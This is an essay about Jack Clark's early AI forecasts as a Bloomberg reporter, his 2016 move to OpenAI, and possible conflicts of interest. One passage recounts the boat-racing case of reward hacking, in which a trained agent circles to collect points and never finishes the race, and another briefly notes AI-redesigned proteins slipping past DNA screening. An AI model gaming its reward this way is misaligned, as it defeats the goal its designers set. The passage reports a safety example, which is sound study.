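Clark (2015), in *Why Deep Learning Will Lead To New, Troublesome Art*, opened with an imagined raid on a Berlin gallery in 2017. People in suits confiscate sculptures of mutant sheep because an AI system generated them "using proprietary data". The post was about a new technique for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. Other programmers had copied it within days, using free software. Clark predicted that artists would feed such systems whatever pictures they liked, that this could anger rights holders, and that arguments about fair use would follow. (Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission.)

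The disputes came, but later, and the defendants were AI companies. Clark had imagined artists getting in trouble for using others' data, but here artists were among the rights holders who sued. In January 2023 three artists sued the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the photo agency Getty Images began its own case against Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. A London court largely rejected Getty's claims in November 2025. Authors also sued Anthropic over pirated copies of their books, and the company settled.

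He was right that the argument would be about training data, which was not obvious when the best-known AI pictures were psychedelic dogs.

### Deep learning in other fields

In April 2016 Clark forecast that deep learning would spread to "an ever-expanding number of domains", provided they had large data sets, powerful computers and interested experts. Clark (2016), in *Why AI development is going to get even faster*, drew on a book of interviews by David Beyer. Robots were learning to pick up unfamiliar objects, and the company Deep Genomics was using machine learning to interpret the genome. Clark argued that the fields adopting deep learning would also speed up AI, because their specialists would bring their own ideas.

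AI did spread, most clearly in biology. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a deep-learning system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In October 2025 Clark described a study in which researchers used free AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins, and some designs got past the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. In 2026 he told Odd Lots that AI was starting to speed up expert work in biology, mathematics and physics, and mentioned that the mathematician Terence Tao now uses AI systems in his work.

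Robotics has progressed more slowly. In March 2025 he described on the podcast Conversations with Tyler a recent attempt to train humanlike robot hands, in which the best success rate was 60 percent. He said he wouldn't buy a robot butler that held his baby with that accuracy.

In the 2016 post, Clark also identified the biggest gap in the field: nobody knew how to get computers to learn about the world without explicit labels or rewards. He called this the "trillion-dollar" unknown. He noted that some researchers hoped to solve it with generative models, which learn to produce new examples of their data, and that OpenAI had just hired Alec Radford, who worked on them. Two years later, Radford was the lead author of the paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, which learned mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Clark was right to point to generative models, though he did not foresee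 that text prediction would be the answer.

### The Nvidia story

Clark also noticed that researchers kept training their neural networks on Nvidia's graphics processors, chips originally designed for video games. He told Odd Lots that he had pitched a story saying that every AI research paper used Nvidia's chips but "failed to get it across the line", and Bloomberg never published it. In the other transcript he remembers insisting that "it's not AMD, it's Nvidia", referring to Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips.

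This is a recollection from ten years later, and nobody from Bloomberg seems to have given their side. But it fits what he wrote soon after leaving. In December 2016 Clark titled a newsletter item "AMD finally acknowledges deep learning" and warned that AMD would have trouble catching up because Nvidia's programming software was so popular.

"Every single paper" was surely an exaggeration, but the observation would have been unusually valuable to Bloomberg's readers, many of whom are professional investors. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

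### Too early and too cautious

"I've consistently underestimated AI progress," Clark told Conversations with Tyler. As an example, he said in 2026 that he had not expected AI to have more or less automated coding by then.

This seems to conflict with his early forecasts, which tended to predict changes too soon. In December 2016 he bet that fake images would be as much of a problem as fake written news within a year, but convincing images on demand did not become widely available until 2022. He probably overestimated how soon laboratory results would change everyday life and underestimated how far the same methods could go. The admission is also mainly about his years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't tell us much about his reporting. He also now helps run a company that benefits when people believe AI will exceed expectations.

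He still expects the physical world to slow AI down. In a March 2025 interview with Tyler Cowen, he predicted that the American economy would be growing 3 to 5 percent a year in ten years, far below the 20 or 30 percent Cowen often heard from others. He added that this might be another underestimate.

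## Why did he leave journalism for OpenAI in 2016?

Clark left Bloomberg because he had come to think that AI mattered more than anything else he could work on. He wrote this to a colleague two weeks before the news was public, so he didn't come up with the reason later. How and when OpenAI recruited him is much less clear.

### From a conference to a resignation

Clark met Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now Anthropic's chief executive, at a conference in 2015. Clark recalled the meeting in December 2024, in a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published. He said he had tried to interview Amodei, and mentioned Google's press office and reading all of Amodei's research papers. Amodei then started talking about the paper he had been writing at the time, so it isn't clear whether the interview happened. OpenAI did not exist until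 December 2015, so Clark probably just wanted Amodei as a source at that point.

The first issue of Import AI, the weekly newsletter on AI research that Clark still writes, came out on 1 August 2016 under the title *GANs, ML bias, and a neural net Benjamin Franklin* (Clark, 2016). It was a page of short items, several with jokes. Clark returned to the subject of his July story about Google's data centres and asked what else reinforcement learning might be able to run, suggesting tasks such as fighting wildfires and managing the power grid. He also gave readers a question from a test of machine reading that he thought a computer would probably get wrong: if Joan thanked Susan for all the help she had given, who gave the help? He did not mention Bloomberg or OpenAI in the issue.

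The next day Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg colleague who now co-hosts Odd Lots, sent Clark a private message asking whether he had left. In his reply, which Weisenthal read out on Odd Lots in 2026, Clark said he had and would announce it publicly soon. He planned to take a couple of months to study AI properly and then leave journalism for something else connected to AI, though he didn't mention OpenAI. He thought "AI is more important than anything else", so it was best to optimise for that.

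This message complicates the dates, because Roush reported that Clark left in the week of 8 August. Clark had probably resigned by 2 August and was working out his notice, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, he had already decided to leave when Import AI began, though most readers still knew him as a Bloomberg reporter.

The public announcement came on 16 August, on Twitter and OpenAI's website. Six days later Clark told his newsletter readers under the heading "OpenAI imports Jack". He wrote that he would start in a few weeks and continue the newsletter in his spare time.

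### His reasons, then and later

Clark's public reasons in 2016 were brief and hopeful. He tweeted that he was joining because "AI is tremendously important", and Business Insider quoted a second tweet saying OpenAI could do "immense good for the world" and achieve scientific breakthroughs along the way. Neither tweet mentioned danger. He knew the arguments about AI risk, and in the first issue of Import AI he had joked that MIRI's greatest achievement that year was inventing the term "Vingean reflection". But there is little sign that fear drove the move.

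In later accounts, he also described being frustrated. He said in the 2024 conversation that he had made graphs of ImageNet results in 2014 and tried to get stories published about them, and that people thought he was "completely mad". He described similar resistance to the Nvidia article, which Bloomberg never ran. He may be exaggerating the resistance a little, since Bloomberg did publish his article with six charts in December 2015.

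Clark made Bloomberg an offer, which he remembers as "Let me become your full-time AI reporter and double my salary". He knew the answer would be no. He went to sleep, woke up and resigned. Because he asked for both things at once, we can't tell whether Bloomberg would have given him the beat without the raise. The anecdote also undercuts his claim to have been the world's only neural network reporter. If he was still asking to cover AI full-time in 2016, he wasn't already doing so, and the claim is wrong even if it counts only full-time reporters.

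Clark has also given a more technical explanation, in which his move to OpenAI followed from the subject he already covered. In his October 2025 speech, he said he became a technology journalist because he was convinced that the big new data centres would matter to civilisation, although he didn't know how. Then machine learning "started to work" by using more data and computing power than before.

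Some of this is probably hindsight. Clark did give cheap computing as a cause of progress in 2015, so the idea wasn't new to him. But he told Odd Lots that he had been a "technological pessimist", meaning he expected AI to keep improving, but less dramatically than some colleagues did. He said he changed his mind because systems that got smarter as companies trained them with more computing power had repeatedly proved him wrong over the previous few years. He could have joined OpenAI in 2016 without believing that scale would be enough. He only had to think that AI was the most important thing happening and prefer working on it to reporting on it.

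### The case for staying

Clark's editor, Alistair Barr, told him on a bench overlooking San Francisco Bay that the move was a terrible idea. As Barr remembers it, OpenAI was less than a year old, fairly obscure, and known mainly for money from Elon Musk, whose support was uneven. It didn't seem to have much direction, and Barr couldn't see how it would ever fund itself except by asking Musk for more. Clark already had a fairly stable job covering some of the biggest companies in the world. Barr admits that he also had a selfish reason to object, since Clark was good at covering Google and AI and Barr wanted to keep him.

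Others agreed with Barr. Clark says he still has emails from 2016 telling him, "You're making the worst mistake of your life".

Business Insider reported that OpenAI had more than $1 billion in backing from Musk, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and others, which made it sound richer than Barr's account does. But the billion was a pledge, and the donors handed over only a fraction of it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm because it couldn't raise enough as a charity to pay for the computing it wanted, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Barr was right that the original plan had a funding gap, but he didn't foresee that the technology would become valuable enough for a company to fill it.

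Clark's later fortune is a poor test of Barr's advice, although Barr presents himself as wrong and Clark as right, and the headline on his article calls Clark an "AI billionaire". The fortune came from Anthropic, which nobody could have predicted in 2016, and Barr isn't sure that Clark got any shares in OpenAI. A sensible person could have looked at OpenAI that summer and stayed at Bloomberg. Leaving made sense mainly for someone who already shared Clark's beliefs about AI and cared more about them than about a steady job.

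### What OpenAI hired him to do

OpenAI gave Clark the title of Strategy and Communications Director and said he would help with "community outreach, policy, communications, and strategy". Clark described the job more clearly in *Medical-grade machine learning in Uganda, free data, and a personal announcement*, writing that it "basically entails explaining AI to the world", including journalists, researchers and regulators.

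The announcement presented his journalism as his qualification and linked to four of his articles. OpenAI chose someone who had shown that he could read and explain the research, and who had also written about the field's social problems.

Clark was still an unusual recruit, because the other four permanent staff welcomed in the announcement had technical backgrounds. Scott Gray, for example, had written some of the fastest code available for running neural networks on graphics processors. Another was Amodei, whom OpenAI introduced partly by citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper Clark had reported on two months earlier.

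In December 2016 the two wrote a post for OpenAI called "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild", about a program learning to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting certain targets, so its boat left the course and drove in circles, hitting the same targets over and over, crashing into walls and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. This was a real case of the reward hacking that the paper had illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot. Clark recalled in 2025 that Amodei loved the boat because it "explains the safety problem".

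Clark's job soon shifted towards government. By April 2018 he still had the same title but focused on AI policy, according to a biography published by the US House of Representatives (2018). He had taken part in events with Congress's audit office and the Army Cyber Institute, and had joined a think tank's task force on AI and national security.

### Was there a conflict of interest?

In June 2016 Clark covered a paper with a co-author from OpenAI, and by August he had a job there. A reporter who is discussing a job with an organisation should normally tell an editor and stop covering it. This would have applied to Clark if he had begun discussing the job by June.

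None of the accounts by Clark, Barr or OpenAI gives a date for the first talks. Barr says Clark told him he was quitting to join OpenAI, but doesn't say in which month. If Barr remembers the conversation correctly and Clark had resigned by 2 August, the talks had probably started by July. They could have begun in the spring, or a week before he resigned. The timing is a reason to ask the question, but it isn't evidence that he did anything wrong.

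The possible overlap is also fairly short. The RankBrain story, the criticism of Apple's secrecy and the article about AI's breakthrough year all came out before OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015, so it can't have influenced them. Only one of the paper's six authors worked at OpenAI, while three worked at Google, which announced the paper. Several other outlets covered it in much the same tone. Any publicity went mostly to Google, although Amodei was about to leave Google for OpenAI. Nobody has said whether Clark knew that.

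A clearer but very minor case of non-disclosure appears in the second issue of Clark's newsletter, *Microsoft's AI chips, George Hotz's bandwidth bill, and Spy! VS Spy!* Clark told readers that OpenAI's Ian Goodfellow would answer questions online on 11 August. He had very probably agreed to join OpenAI by then, but he didn't say so. The mention took up half a sentence, and the other half advertised a similar session with Google's researchers. Disclosing the job would also have meant announcing it early.

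Clark could also have lost some distance from his sources even without a job offer, because he spent years reading their papers and came to share their view of how much AI mattered. Weisenthal's co-host, Tracy Alloway, joked that Clark had "truly learned from his sources". His Bloomberg stories show mild signs of this in how they framed the RankBrain test and in their generous estimate of DeepMind's energy savings, but both flattered Google rather than OpenAI.

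### What he kept from reporting

Clark's newsletter, Import AI, changed less than his job did. The second issue still read like journalism. In it, he reported a company founder's release plans with the words "Rosa tells me" and compared a computer-hacking program to "a sophisticated, thieving octopus". After the move, he put OpenAI's news under its own label. In December 2016, he used "ALERT! PROTOCOL BREAK FOR OPENAI ANNOUNCEMENT" to introduce Universe, software for training and measuring AI systems on a huge range of games and websites.

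Readers knew of his interest from the label, but they were still reading an employee's enthusiasm. In a 2020 interview with Weights & Biases, *Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, Clark said plainly that Universe had failed. The games ran separately from the AI system and communicated with it over a network, and reinforcement learning couldn't cope with the delays. An outside reporter might have asked about that at the launch, though Clark deserves some credit for admitting it later.

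Clark kept explaining AI at OpenAI, but to a different audience. On the day in February 2019 when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, he spoke on *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He called himself a translator and said he spent perhaps half his time talking to policymakers and others about where AI was heading. He said companies usually sent someone who knew politics but relied on a technical colleague back at the office, so neither side learned as much as it could. Clark could talk about the technology himself. He also urged people to start newsletters, because legislators' staff in every country he had visited wanted more to read about AI.

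Clark still thought like a reporter when he dealt with the press. OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and put that concern at the centre of its announcement. Clark compared this to a lawnmower company telling the press that its new mower leaks a bit of oil. He reasoned that journalists thought the harms of AI got too little coverage, so a company that raised them itself might start a better discussion. By 2020 he thought OpenAI had made "a classic error" by worrying more about what later versions might do than about the one it had. There turned out to be relatively little misuse. His early forecasts as a reporter also tended to come true later than he expected.

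He also kept measuring progress in AI. He helped run Stanford's AI Index, which tracks the field, and told Weights & Biases that he had a big folder of graphs. The ones that worried him in 2020 showed how well computers could recognise the same person in different camera footage. Performance was "going up like a hockey stick" and the cost was falling, and he feared that this would make mass surveillance cheap. It would have made a good story at Bloomberg, but he said it wasn't helpful for OpenAI to give that warning because it was "sort of the wrong message", although he could mention it now and then in his newsletter.

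### His advice to reporters

In January 2024, when Clark was running policy at Anthropic, Axios asked him whether the press was covering AI well. "Pretty much!" he said, adding that the media now cared about the subject and that many reporters were looking past the headlines to power, regulation, benefits and real harms.

Clark suggested three stories he would write if he were still a journalist. He would report on what people are actually trying to do with AI and what that looks like, find the craziest thing he could do with AI products anyone can buy, and check whether the government has the offices and money to regulate the industry. Axios pointed out that it had published a version of the last story the same month.

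These are good ideas, and they differ from his old advice to Barr, which was to read the research papers. In 2016 most of the interesting systems were inside laboratories, and the papers were often the best way to learn about them. By 2024 a reporter could open a chatbot and try things. But none of his three stories is about what the AI companies are doing, and Clark worked for one of the companies that reporters most needed to examine.
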